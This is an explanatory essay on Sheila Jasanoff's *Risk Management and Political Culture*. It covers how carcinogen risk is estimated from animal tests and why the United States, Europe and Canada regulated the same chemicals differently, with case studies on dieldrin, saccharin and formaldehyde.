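# Sheila Jasanoff's Risk Management and Political Culture and the politics of risk assessment

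## How regulators estimate the cancer risk of a chemical

*Risk Management and Political Culture* (1986) is a short book by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, law and politics, about how Western democracies regulate chemicals that may cause cancer. Jasanoff asked why governments with the same scientific evidence make different decisions. National policies on health and environmental risks kept diverging even after governments came to rely on science to regulate them. Many policy analysts had assumed that a shared body of science would override national politics, as Jasanoff recalled in a later essay, *Technological Risk and Cultures of Rationality*.

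Jasanoff came to the subject indirectly, as she told Iqbal (2022) in *Fifteen Questions*. She went to Germany to study chemistry, switched to linguistics, took a doctorate in it at Harvard and then went to law school, mostly for practical reasons. When her husband got a tenured post at Cornell University, the town was too small to support an environmental law practice, so she moved into what became science and technology studies, the study of how societies produce and use scientific knowledge. She was founding chair of Cornell's department in that field from 1991, moved to Harvard in 1998 and won the Holberg Prize, a Norwegian award for the humanities and social sciences, in 2022.

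Jasanoff explains in *Risk and Regulation* that her first research project in the new field compared how the United States and three European countries regulated cancer-causing chemicals. It led to *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), which she wrote with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen. *Risk Management and Political Culture* followed in 1986. It runs to 93 pages and also covers Canada, as Short (1990) notes in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. In a passage that Cohen (1999) quotes in his *Editorial Introduction* to a journal issue on risk, Jasanoff remarked that surprisingly little research had compared how societies think about risks and try to control them. She partly blamed the "provincialism" of policy analysts, who treated each country's decisions as the product of its own laws and procedures.

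Jasanoff found marked national differences in how governments dealt with conflicting interpretations of the evidence. Those differences are hard to follow without knowing what the evidence was. For most suspected carcinogens (substances that cause cancer), it consists of tests on a few groups of rats or mice and a long calculation based on the results.

### Acting before the deaths

When President Nixon set up the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, he gave it the job of abating pollution, which meant harms that people could already observe. Congress was passing more ambitious laws at the same time. *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA* (Jasanoff, 1992) traces the change through the statutes. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required an ample margin of safety for public health, and under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 the agency had to regulate any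 substance that presented an "unreasonable risk". Also in 1976, in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a federal appeals court held that the agency did not need certainty of harm before it restricted an industry, writing that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties."

Workers had sickened and died from asbestos before the United States acted, and Jasanoff argues that the politics of the 1970s ruled out waiting for such harm again. The EPA had to find and restrict suspected carcinogens before anyone had conclusive proof that they caused cancer in people.

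Evidence from people is the most convincing kind, but it is slow and difficult to collect. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explained why in *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the opening chapter of its report. Often the risk is low and few people have been exposed to the substance. Many years can pass between exposure and disease, and people are exposed to many substances at once. Most chemicals in the environment had never been studied in people. A new chemical has no record of human exposure to study, and the committee did not want one released and found years later to be a powerful carcinogen.

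Regulators were left with animal tests. Scientists broadly agreed that a substance which produces tumours in animals would do the same in people, and the committee judged animal tests to be generally reliable indicators. But the methods for calculating risk from these tests were new. In 1961, Mantel and Bryan published the first paper on estimating low-dose risk from high-dose animal tests, according to the National Academies, the Research Council's parent body. Laboratories standardised the tests only in the 1960s and 1970s, and regular formal assessments began in the late 1970s.

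### Hazard, risk and threshold

A hazard is something that can cause harm, no matter how likely the harm is. In regulation, a risk is the probability of a harm, usually considered along with its size. Benzopyrene, a carcinogen in soot and cigarette smoke, is a hazard even in a sealed jar, but the risk depends on how much of it gets into people.

A regulator can in principle act on the hazard alone, without estimating how many cancers a given amount of a chemical would cause. The Delaney clause, a provision of US food law, comes close to this by forbidding most food additives that cause cancer. Jasanoff's 1986 book, as Short quotes it, refers to the "impracticability" of this zero-risk approach. The approach was difficult because better testing kept identifying new suspected carcinogens, many of them in common use, and better instruments kept detecting them at lower concentrations.

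The older way of setting limits for poisons assumed a threshold, a dose below which a substance does no harm. Toxicologists looked for a dose that had no effect on test animals, then applied a safety factor to get an allowable dose for people. This works well enough if the threshold exists, but for cancer, nobody could demonstrate a no-effect dose other than zero. If any dose might carry some risk, an agency that does not want to ban every carcinogen needs to know roughly how large the risk is. Agencies usually estimate it through quantitative risk assessment, which uses data and assumptions to calculate a numerical estimate of risk.

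### The four steps

The National Research Council's 1983 report, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, divided the procedure into the four steps that became standard. Congress had ordered the study after disputes over saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and other substances.

In **hazard identification**, assessors determine whether the substance can cause cancer. They draw on studies of people where they exist, animal tests, quick laboratory tests for gene damage, and any resemblance between the substance's molecule and those of known carcinogens. The quick tests and molecular comparisons are mainly useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the committee's view, a positive gene-damage test would rarely if ever be enough to identify a carcinogen without a positive animal test.

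**Dose-response assessment** estimates how the probability of disease changes with the dose. In the standard animal test of the time, one group of rats or mice received the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group received half that dose, and a control group received none. High doses give a small experiment the best chance of detecting a carcinogen, but regulators care about doses far below those tested. Assessors must therefore extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from rodents to people.

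**Exposure assessment** estimates how much of a chemical different people take in. Direct measurements are often missing, so assessors apply figures from one group of workers to others, or model how a chemical travels from a chimney to a neighbourhood. Exposure also depends on people's habits, since using a solvent in a small closed room gives a much higher dose than using it outdoors. Some people are more susceptible than others, and some substances are more harmful in combination. Asbestos and cigarette smoke together, for example, cause far more cancer than would be expected from the figures for each alone.

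**Risk characterization** puts the dose-response and exposure results together into an estimate of how much disease to expect, with a description of the uncertainty.

The committee treated the decision about what to do with the estimate as a separate step, called risk management, which weighs costs, law and values. It advised agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between risk assessment and risk management, so that a reader could tell the findings and judgments in an assessment from the economic and political reasons for a regulation. Some critics of the agencies wanted to go further and move risk assessment into a separate organisation, but the committee rejected that. It argued that assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other, and that reorganising would not solve the basic problem, which was how little anyone knew about the substances.

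The committee acknowledged that risk assessment involves policy choices. At many points the data are insufficient, and the assessor has to choose among several scientifically plausible ways to proceed. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" and wanted agencies to write them down in advance as uniform guidelines, with room for exceptions.

### A worked example

An example with an invented chemical shows how much the estimated risk depends on those choices. Among rats that receive 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every day, ten more in every hundred develop tumours than among untreated rats. People take in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day, one ten-thousandth of the rats' dose. Regulators must estimate the extra lifetime risk to a person from these figures.

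One method is to draw a straight line from the rat result to zero risk at zero dose. A ten-thousandth of the dose then carries a ten-thousandth of the risk, which is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001, or 10 extra cases per million people.

If risk is instead proportional to the square of the dose, the 0.0001 is multiplied in twice. The estimate is then 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.0001, which is one in a billion, or 0.001 case per million. If the chemical has a threshold above the human dose, the estimate is zero cases.

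The half-dose group is too small to show which curve is right. Suppose it had 50 rats, each given 5 milligrams per kilogram. The straight line implies 5% extra tumours, or 2.5 rats. The squared curve implies 2.5%, or 1.25 rats. A threshold at 1 milligram per kilogram, with a straight line above it, implies 2.2 rats. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of one rat. Yet at the doses people receive, the straight-line and squared estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, and the threshold curve implies no extra risk.

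The calculations above assume that a milligram per kilogram of body weight is the same dose in rats and people. Assessors could instead match doses by body surface area, on the ground that many bodily processes run faster, relative to weight, in small animals. Surface area grows roughly as weight to the power of two thirds, so a larger animal has less surface per kilogram. For a 0.35 kg rat and a 70 kg person, the correction factor is the cube root of 70 ÷ 0.35, or about 5.8. The person's dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram is then equivalent to about 0.0058 in the rat, and the straight-line estimate rises from 10 cases per million to about 58.

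| Assumed relation of risk to dose | Extra rats with tumours, of 50 at half dose | Cases per million people, scaled by weight | Cases per million people, scaled by body surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 2.5 | 10 | about 58 |
| Square of the dose | 1.25 | 0.001 | about 0.03 |
| Threshold at 1 mg per kg | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The same rat data produce different estimates of how many cancers would occur if 200 million people took in this dose. The straight line gives 2,000 with one scaling and nearly 12,000 with the other. The squared curve, scaled by weight, gives 0.2.

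Real data show much the same pattern. The National Research Council printed five curves for a single experiment with benzopyrene in mice. All of them fitted the results reasonably well, but they diverged below the tested doses, in the range that interested regulators. The committee also reported that several scaling methods were in use, with no established scientific basis for preferring one to another.

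### What could decide between the models

The direct way to estimate the risk would be to test animals at the doses people receive, but this would take too many animals. For the invented chemical, a true risk of 10 in a million means one extra tumour in every 100,000 rats. Even if untreated rats never developed this tumour, an experimenter would need to test about 300,000 rats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But untreated rats do get tumours. If 10% of them develop this one, the experiment has to distinguish 10% from 10.001%, which takes roughly 14 billion rats in each group by the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the effect).

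The largest study as of 1983, known as ED01, used 24,000 animals. Its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while agencies often worried about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The study also didn't settle the argument over thresholds. Its bladder-cancer results at first appeared to show a threshold, but when analysts replotted them on a finer scale, tumours rose with dose even at the lowest doses. Even a clear threshold in laboratory animals might not identify a dose that is safe for everyone, because people vary in susceptibility.

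For a few common air pollutants, such as ozone and carbon monoxide, there may be enough evidence of health effects in people at everyday levels that regulators don't need to extrapolate to lower doses, according to the EPA's *NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*. For most toxic air pollutants, the available studies involve much higher exposures.

Biological evidence is more promising. A very high dose may overwhelm the body's normal ability to break down a chemical, in which case tumours at that dose are poor evidence of the risk at low doses. Sometimes the real carcinogen is a product that the body makes from the chemical, and rats may make much more or less of it than people do. Measuring how much of the carcinogen reaches the affected organ would help with both problems, as would knowing how it causes cancer. Some scientists argued that chemicals which damage genes directly are unlikely to have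 a threshold and that a threshold is more plausible for others, though this was in dispute in 1983. Most specialists were at least willing to reject, on biological grounds, the one curve of the five that makes low doses more dangerous than a straight line does, because they could hardly imagine a mechanism for it.

For most chemicals such evidence was missing, but the agency still had to produce a figure. It used a default assumption, which is what an agency relies on when the evidence does not settle a scientific question. In its 1986 guidelines the EPA chose the "linearized multistage" model, which treats cancer as the result of several successive changes in a cell. At low doses, the model's graph of risk against dose is a straight line through zero. In the invented example, this gives an estimate of 10 or 58 cases per million, but never 0.001. The guidelines allowed a different model where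 there was good evidence about how the body handles the chemical or how the cancer arises. Jasanoff points out that the agency still decided when that evidence was good enough.

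## Why countries with the same evidence regulated chemicals differently

The EPA's practice of estimating cancers per million people from rodent tumours was largely American. European regulators had the same rodent studies but mostly did not make this calculation. They judged the weight of the evidence, reading all the studies together, strong and weak, to decide whether the substance was dangerous enough to restrict. Jasanoff reported this contrast in her 1986 book. In her later essay she added that Americans also preferred formal, quantitative methods for assessing costs and benefits, and even the effects of regulation on social justice.

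### What Jasanoff compared

Because the 1986 book compares how countries regulated a single kind of hazard, it offers a rough natural experiment. If the science alone determined policy, the governments should have regulated that hazard similarly. The experiment is rough because the countries also differed in law, industry and party politics, and there are too few of them to separate the effects of those differences.

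According to Short's account of the book, governments differed at almost every stage of regulation. Their criteria for identifying and classifying carcinogens varied and kept changing. They also defined risk assessment differently, divided the work differently between scientists and regulators, and allowed different amounts of public debate. Classification mattered a great deal because, once the zero-risk approach had proved impracticable, a "working consensus" formed that substances shown to cause cancer in people or animals deserved the strictest controls. Governments still disagreed about what evidence was enough to show that a substance caused cancer.

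The biggest difference was between the United States and the other countries. Americans argued about carcinogens in open, formal and adversarial proceedings, with public hearings and a Freedom of Information Act. Jasanoff described the European and Canadian systems as "informal, confidential, consultative, and cooperative".

Countries also differ over who counts as an expert and who can take part in decisions. American agencies choose advisers mainly for technical competence and often require them to show political independence. Elsewhere, advisory committees often include representatives of industry and labour, and people accept a committee's judgment partly because its members represent those the decision will affect. Any American can comment on a proposed rule, but in most European countries a group needs official recognition before it can take part.

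### From lawsuits to numbers

Jasanoff partly attributed the American style to "the extraordinary judicialization of the American administrative process" over the previous forty years, by which she meant the growing role of courts and court-like procedure. The federal Administrative Procedure Act lets courts check whether an agency's decision is arbitrary or capricious. Companies and campaign groups can sue over an agency's technical analysis as well as its procedure. In 1999, for example, a federal appeals court struck down proposed limits on airborne particles in a case about the government's technical analysis. Jasanoff wrote that such lawsuits were virtually unheard of in other countries.

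An official who expects a court challenge needs to show how the agency reached its decision. A calculation with written assumptions can look more methodical and less arbitrary than an expert's overall impression of the studies. American judges required agencies to show "reasoned decision making". According to a summary by the legal scholar William Rodgers, which Jasanoff quotes in her 1992 history of the EPA, agencies had to spell out their assumptions, disclose their methods, explain inconsistencies and rebut contrary evidence.

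The EPA's written rules for identifying carcinogens grew under this pressure. In 1972 the agency relied on seven "cancer principles" when it cancelled the registration of the pesticide DDT. Other pesticide manufacturers went to court over restrictions on their products, and by 1975, when the agency turned to heptachlor and chlordane, it had seventeen principles. In 1985 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued thirty-one for the whole government, which each agency could supplement with its own guidelines. That count is not strictly comparable with the EPA's, and some of the growth may reflect advances in science. But Jasanoff's argument also rests on her finding that the EPA had adopted written principles largely under pressure of litigation.

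The principles were meant to protect the EPA, but each one gave the agency's opponents something specific to dispute. Jasanoff explains the problem by comparing regulation with ordinary science. When scientists accept a finding, they use it in further work and eventually stop asking how the first laboratory reached it. A regulator's finding that a chemical causes cancer leads to a ban or a limit, and other scientists do not test it. Its authority depends on how the agency reached it, and the EPA had opened that process to inspection.

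By the mid-1980s most of the important participants in American regulation had a position on how to assess cancer risk. The chemical industry had formed the American Industrial Health Council, which pressed for less cautious assumptions. The White House budget office and committees of the National Research Council also criticised the agency, while environmental groups and unions mostly defended its cautious assumptions. Jasanoff wrote that the scientific positions had come to bear "an uncanny resemblance" to the divisions in environmental politics.

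The EPA also looked for outside scientists who could vouch for its reasoning. It first asked Umberto Saffiotti of the National Cancer Institute to refine the principles, but critics saw him as a partisan of regulation. Roy Albert of New York University then helped draft the 1976 guidelines, but the agency's own experts kept so much control that the guidelines persuaded few people. The agency did better with the 1986 revision, when it worked closely with its Science Advisory Board.

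Jasanoff's co-author Ronald Brickman explained in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation* (1984) why European officials felt less need than American ones to justify their decisions by science. Officials can also justify a decision by their rank or by having involved the affected parties, he argued. In the United States, rank counts for little because Congress, the courts and the White House all intervene in an agency's work. Bargains do not hold either, because whoever loses in one forum can try another, so American officials have to rely on science.

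A European official could rely on a cabinet with a parliamentary majority, a public used to deferring to the civil service, and a standing committee in which experts and interest groups had already bargained. France's committee on the environmental toxicity of chemicals, for instance, would ask one member for a report and make a recommendation at the next full session. This took a few months, while an American agency might spend years and thousands of hours of work.

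### The costs of openness and secrecy

According to Short, Jasanoff thought the American style was often needlessly cumbersome, slow and expensive, and argued that it could paralyse decisions and weaken the government's capacity to act.

Brickman saw more in favour of the American system. It generated more information about chemicals and made it harder for anyone to gain power by monopolising technical knowledge. European committees avoided many public fights, but they could hide scientific uncertainty to reach a compromise. The public then could not tell how much of the decision was science and how much was bargaining.

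Short's main criticism was that Jasanoff left out the people directly at risk and played down distrust. He argued that workers and consumers had good reasons for suspicion, because officials had not always been candid, many people could not choose a safer job, and the harms and benefits were unfairly shared. This criticism is fair, and it also affects her causal account. If some of the litigation she complained about arose because people distrusted an agency, a faster, more private procedure would not remove that distrust.

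In her later essay, Jasanoff paid more attention to distrust, writing that public acquiescence in a closed system can hide alienation, which may erupt into mass protest. Her example of failing trust was the 1996 scare over BSE, or mad cow disease. British policy had traditionally relied on civil servants whose integrity and judgment nobody was supposed to doubt. During the scare, Europe's ministers argued for weeks over how many cows to slaughter, and butchers put up signs promising that they sold no British beef. A British minister, John Gummer, told the public that his family would keep eating it.

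### Political culture and its rivals

Jasanoff concluded in 1986 that the ways experts, policymakers and the public deal with one another reflect basic features of a country's political culture. She uses "political culture" to mean whatever makes a government's actions distinctively national, even among countries with similar economies and political philosophies. There are several competing explanations.

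Economic interest is the simplest explanation. France, which depended heavily on nuclear power, reacted mildly to Chernobyl. Britain and the United States, which produced acid rain, were slower to control sulphur than Canada and Norway, which received it. But Jasanoff objects that analysts use economics to explain one case and history to explain the next, so no general pattern emerges. Her other objection is that governments often choose policies that burden their own industries. Economic interest is also better at explaining how strict a rule is than why one government calculates a risk while another relies on a committee's judgment.

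**Formal political structure** is a stronger rival explanation. An agency that both promotes and regulates an industry tends to accept more risk, which is why American environmentalists fought to take pesticide regulation away from the Department of Agriculture. Structure can also explain why American officials relied on numerical risk estimates, since they faced challenges from courts and competing branches of government that European officials mostly did not.

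The historian Theodore Porter developed a more general version of this argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials adopt strict quantitative rules when they are too weak for others to trust their judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers tightened its cost-benefit methods as rival agencies and private companies attacked its projects, while France's elite state engineers had the standing to use more discretion. If Porter is right, a special cultural fondness for numbers isn't needed to explain why Americans rely on them, and French officials would adopt similar rules if they had to answer to American courts.

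Jasanoff accepts that divided power is plausibly linked to formal analysis, but she objects that structural accounts take institutions for granted. These accounts do not easily explain why institutions change, how social movements spread across borders, or why similar states hold different values about technology.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied **cultural theory** to risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982). The theory uses "culture" in a different sense, to mean types of social organisation that can occur in any country. Douglas classifies groups by how hierarchical they are and how firmly they separate themselves from outsiders. A bureaucracy scores high on both, and its members tend to believe that qualified people can manage nature with the right rules. Entrepreneurs score low on both and tend to think that nature will recover by itself.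 In each case the belief helps to preserve the group's way of life. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that American environmentalists readily linked pollution to disease because they were organised like sects.

Jasanoff doubts that so few types can describe a large company, let alone a nation. Studies of public attitudes find more ambivalence than the theory allows. The theory also does not easily explain why people change their minds, as German environmentalists did when they eventually gave up their outright opposition to biotechnology.

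Jasanoff acknowledges that many scholars regard political culture, her own concept, as "simply the residue" left when other explanations have failed. Her 1986 argument is open to this criticism because the main causes it gives for the American style of regulation are laws and legal procedures. Little of the explanation remains without the right to sue, the hearings and the disclosure rules. A lasting national culture also cannot by itself explain why the courts' role grew so much in forty years.

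Culture might still explain why Americans built those procedures. The political scientist David O'Brien, whose book Short reviewed alongside Jasanoff's, argued that Americans bring disputes over science to court because they associate fairness with the judicial process. This is plausible, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence for a litigious culture is the amount of litigation. Surveys of attitudes could provide independent evidence. Weber and Ancker reviewed the research on how people in different countries perceive risk and found cross-cultural differences that nobody had explored systematically.

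Biotechnology gives Jasanoff better evidence for the role of culture. American regulators decided that genetic engineering posed no special hazard as a process and concentrated on its products. British policymakers continued to worry about the process. Germans saw a social danger as well as a physical one, because the technique seemed to give the state power to reshape human identity, and they wanted a law covering the whole enterprise. Court review does not explain why the three countries saw the problem differently, but Germany's memory of Nazi science might. Political structure therefore seems the better explanation of why Americans calculated risks, while culture seems to better explain what each country considered a danger.

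Jasanoff later made the idea of political culture more specific by describing "civic epistemologies", or public ways of knowing, as an integral part of it. This helps address the charge of circularity, because researchers can study what a public accepts as good evidence separately from what its government decides.

### Dieldrin, saccharin and a random sample

In one comparison from before the 1986 book, the countries had nearly the same evidence. Shell made aldrin and dieldrin, two closely related pesticides. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, demanded action against them in 1970. The EPA moved to cancel them in 1972 but let production continue, and the hearings did not start until October 1973. In 1974 the agency's head, Russell Train, suspended them as an "imminent hazard", and much of his evidence came from Shell's own studies of mice and rats, according to the Environmental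 Law Reporter (1974). Mice had developed cancer, mostly of the liver, when their food contained about as much dieldrin as human food did. Shell replied that there was no evidence the results applied to people, as Time reported in *The Dieldrin Dilemma*.

British authorities had the same evidence and did not judge the pesticides carcinogenic. Gillespie, Eva and Johnston (1979), in *Carcinogenic Risk Assessment in the United States and Great Britain*, asked why and found no single cause. The evidence was uncertain, and the two governments applied different standards for calling something a carcinogen. The decisions also depended on which agency was in charge, how each country regulated pesticides, and cultural and economic influences. The case clearly supports Jasanoff's view that evidence alone does not determine the decision, but it gives weaker support to political culture as the cause,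 since culture was only one of several factors that reinforced each other.

Harrison and Hoberg (1994), in *Risk, Science, and Politics*, studied how Canada and the United States regulated seven suspected carcinogens: the pesticides Alar and alachlor, urea-formaldehyde insulation, radon, dioxin, saccharin and asbestos. They compared how strict and timely the decisions were, how officials balanced risks against benefits, how much the public could take part, and how each country interpreted the science. The two countries' styles differed much as Jasanoff had described. Canadian officials decided case by case, in private, and relied on expert judgment. American agencies used standard procedures and published long justifications, which people then contested.

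The decisions themselves followed no such pattern. Canada was stricter on some substances and the United States on others. For example, Canada banned saccharin and the United States did not. According to Simon Dalby's review of their book, Harrison and Hoberg also concluded that American openness and litigation had not necessarily delayed action. This counts against Jasanoff's worry about paralysis, although seven cases are too few to rule it out.

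Canada is also a useful test of whether culture or political structure explains the differences, because it resembles the United States in many ways but has a parliamentary government. Harrison and Hoberg worked from institutional theories, and Kiss, who discusses their results in an article on Canadian chemical policy, stresses differences in legislation. Someone who favours the cultural explanation could answer that Canada has its own political culture. The comparison cannot settle the question, because it cannot separate the effect of any cultural difference from that of the institutional one.

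These researchers all studied substances that were already controversial, which may be unusual cases. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, instead used a random sample to test competing claims, including the claim that legalistic, adversarial procedure makes the United States more precautionary. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States had regulated each one more strictly since 1970. On average they found no significant difference, with some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a synthesis of a later book from the same research, concludes that both sides apply precaution selectively and that the image of a more cautious Europe is largely a stereotype.

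The political scientist David Vogel finds a much sharper change. Vogel wrote in The Regulatory Review that between 1960 and 1990, American standards were likely to be stricter than European ones for pesticides, car emissions, new drugs and much else, but that since then the European Union's new rules have more often been the stricter ones. A research summary from the Scholars Strategy Network attributes the reversal partly to American party politics, which polarised over regulation after 1990. In 1995 the European Union also admitted Sweden, Finland and Austria, three environmentally minded countries. Both were political changes of the 1990s. The reversal is hard to explain by a lasting national culture, since Americans were strict in 1975 but less strict than Europeans thirty years later.

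Hammitt's team and Vogel measured how strict the rules were, whereas Jasanoff's main claim was about how governments reach and defend them. In her later essay, she gives the example of nuclear power, where most of Europe and the United States arrived at the same informal moratorium with different technical justifications. On Hammitt's scale, they would count as equally strict. The random sample is good evidence against the idea that either side is generally more cautious, but it is barely relevant to her claim about style. A comparable test of style would sample regulatory decisions and count how often each government published a numerical estimate and how often it relied on a committee's judgment.

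Such a test would also need to treat European countries separately. Morag-Levine (2014) observes in *The History of Precaution* that recent comparisons mostly treat the European Union as a single unit, whereas Jasanoff's generation studied individual countries. An average for the whole Union hides the difference between Britain, which relied on trusted civil servants, and Germany, which relied on agreement among representative experts.

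## The judgments inside a risk estimate and who should make them

Jasanoff's early work compared how governments used scientific evidence, but in the 1990s she looked more closely at the risk estimates themselves. In her 1993 editorial *Bridging the Two Cultures of Risk Analysis*, she asked what social scientists had contributed to the field over the previous fifteen years. One of the two cultures includes mathematics, biostatistics, toxicology and engineering, and the other includes law, psychology, sociology and economics.

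According to the editorial's abstract, Jasanoff saw substantial progress in bringing the two groups together but thought risk analysis still needed continual monitoring. Her topics included the "micro-worlds" of risk assessment, the assumptions that constrain it, and exchange programmes. Such programmes make sense if specialists have trouble seeing their own assumptions. An American toxicologist whose colleagues all extrapolate from rats in the same way has little reason to see the method as a choice until someone points out that European regulators mostly do without it. In a summary of her research, Jasanoff writes that cultural preferences built into analytic methods become "invisible, apolitical, and taken for granted".

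### Three assumptions in the calculation

In *The Songlines of Risk* (1999), Jasanoff examined three such assumptions, about causation, agency and uncertainty. The title comes from Bruce Chatwin's book about Aboriginal Australians, for whom, according to Chatwin, the land did not exist until the ancestors sang it. Jasanoff suggests that industrial societies, similarly, can hardly perceive or control a danger until someone has expressed it in the terms of formal risk assessment.

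A cancer assessment normally estimates the effect of one substance by itself. But workers who breathe formaldehyde, a chemical used in plywood glue, foam insulation and embalming fluid, often breathe dust as well. Putnam and Graham (1993), in *Formaldehyde Science*, describe a study of more than 26,500 workers which suggested that the two together might raise the risk of cancer in the upper throat. An estimate for formaldehyde alone would miss any such effect. Testing every combination is impractical, since just twenty chemicals make 190 pairs, and each pair would need its own animal experiment. But leaving a combination out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it adds no risk.

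Focusing on single substances can also exaggerate their danger. The biochemist Bruce Ames argued that most industrial chemicals matter far less than the natural ones in our food. Environmental groups replied that natural carcinogens are no reason to worry less about industrial ones. Jasanoff thinks both sides have a point.

The assumption about agency is that danger lies in things and that people at most make it worse. Jasanoff suspects that this assumption is attractive because things are easier to manage than people. In 1984 a US-designed chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands. Toxicity tests can show how deadly the gas is, but not whether a particular company will contain it. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) notes that the chemical industry improved its accounting and risk communication afterwards, but that nobody developed a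 method for assessing what happens when a technology moves to a very different industrial culture. Engineers do estimate how often operators of nuclear plants make mistakes, so the criticism applies better to chemical regulation than to all risk analysis. But error rates for individuals would still miss failures like the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, where, according to the sociologist Diane Vaughan, responsibility was spread through an organisation and nobody saw the whole problem.

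Jasanoff worries that a number can make ignorance look like measured uncertainty. In 1984 two scientists at the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, a laboratory funded by chemical companies, used rat data to estimate the lifetime cancer risk from breathing 0.1 parts per million of formaldehyde. Their best estimate was 0.25 cases per million people, with an upper 95% limit of 160. When they used the dose reaching the nasal tissue instead of the concentration in the air, the best estimate fell to about 0.005 and the limit to 62. Both limits account for the small number of rats, but not for the chance that the assumed type of dose-response curve is wrong or that rats are a poor guide to people.

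Jasanoff also thinks attitudes to uncertainty vary by country. She contrasts two British analysts, who wanted scientists to admit that they have no way of knowing some things, with an American ecologist, who wanted colleagues to be bolder in characterising uncertainty. Two papers are weak evidence for a national difference, though the contrast fits her earlier findings.

### Scientists' politics and their views on thresholds

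If assessors have to make choices that the data don't settle, their politics might affect those choices. Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, looked for such a link by interviewing 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who specialise in workplace hazards, in North Carolina and in and around New York and Cincinnati. She chose them at random, mostly from professional membership lists.

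Lynn found that 80% of industry scientists believed that carcinogens have thresholds, compared with 37% of those in government. Most academics also believed in thresholds. She also asked whether a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should be considered a carcinogen and therefore a risk to people. In industry, 27% agreed, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government. Belief in thresholds was also more common among those who voted for Reagan in 1980 (31 of 39) than among those who voted for Carter (18 of 36).

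Lynn concluded that when the science is uncertain, scientists consciously or unconsciously let the consequences for regulation influence their choice of models. This may well be true, but a single round of interviews cannot show whether their views on regulation or their scientific views came first. A toxicologist who became convinced in the laboratory that low doses are harmless would have good reason to find regulation too strict, and might then prefer a job in industry. Companies may also hire people who already agree with them. The voting figures aren't broken down by employer, and 74% of the industry scientists had voted for Reagan, so the link between votes and thresholds may partly reflect where people worked. Whether regulators "should" treat a substance as a carcinogen is also partly a policy question, so it is unsurprising that people with different policy views answered it differently.

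Whatever its cause, the correlation matters to an agency seeking advice, because the evidence on thresholds is unsettled and the agency could get a different answer by asking different qualified people. To find out whether employers change scientists' minds, a researcher would need to interview the same people before and after they changed jobs.

### Formaldehyde

The Institute of Toxicology first reported in 1979 that formaldehyde caused nasal cancer in rats. Putnam and Graham report that 103 of the 206 rats that breathed 14.3 parts per million developed the cancer, compared with 2 of 210 at 5.6 parts per million and none of 210 at 2 parts per million. Mice were much less susceptible, with 2 tumours among 60 animals at the highest dose.

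*A Hard Look at Federal Regulation of Formaldehyde* (Ashford, Ryan and Caldart, 1983) reconstructs what the EPA did with this result. In November 1980 a panel of federal scientists advised agencies to presume that formaldehyde posed a cancer risk to people. EPA staff decided in March 1981 that formaldehyde qualified for priority attention, and drafted a public notice. President Reagan's appointees took over the agency in May and delayed the notice. In July and August the new deputy head, John Hernandez, held three closed meetings with staff, industry representatives and a few selected scientists. He called the meetings "exclusively scientific". Jasanoff describes them as a "science court" of mainly industry experts and agency staff. In February 1982 the EPA announced that formaldehyde would not get priority.

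The rat experiment had not changed, but John Todhunter, the official who wrote the detailed justification, gave more weight to several small studies of workers that had found no excess cancer. He concluded that any human problem might be rare or undetectable. Ashford and colleagues object that these studies were too small, and their exposure records too poor, to find much even if the danger was real. This is a good objection whatever one's politics. Todhunter also decided that a risk of 1 in 10,000 or less was not "significant" under the law, which is a policy choice that no experiment could settle.

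The timing makes a political explanation plausible. Todhunter also testified that when he arrived in July 1981, he learned that the agency planned nothing beyond a two-year study of exposure. If so, the decision came before its scientific justification, though that doesn't explain why officials made it. A trade newsletter, citing Todhunter, reported that before the closed meetings, the agency's lawyers had suggested dropping the priority listing.

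The Consumer Product Safety Commission, another federal agency, relied on the same rat data when it banned formaldehyde foam insulation in 1982. It estimated that the insulation would cause up to 1.8 extra cancers for every 10,000 homes. A court overturned the ban a year later. Both agencies were American, so national political culture can't explain why they disagreed.

New evidence later changed the estimate. Researchers at the Institute measured how much formaldehyde bound to DNA in rats' noses and found 10.5 times as much at 6 parts per million as at 2, although the concentration in the air was only three times as high. This suggested that at low concentrations less of the chemical reaches the DNA than a straight line would predict. Monkeys, whose noses are more like ours, had less binding than rats. When EPA staff used these measurements in 1991, their upper estimate of the human risk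 fell to about a sixth of the 1987 figure with the rat data and about a fiftieth with the monkey data. Someone still had to judge whether the measurements were good enough, and a panel of seven outside scientists had rejected an earlier set in 1986.

The EPA was still assessing formaldehyde three decades later. Its leaders cancelled an assessment in 2018 after staff had finished the draft, according to PEER, an advocacy group citing a report by the Government Accountability Office. The agency resumed work in 2021, as Reed (2021) reported in *A Win for Public Health*. The assessment it published in 2024 extrapolated risk in a straight line down to zero dose.

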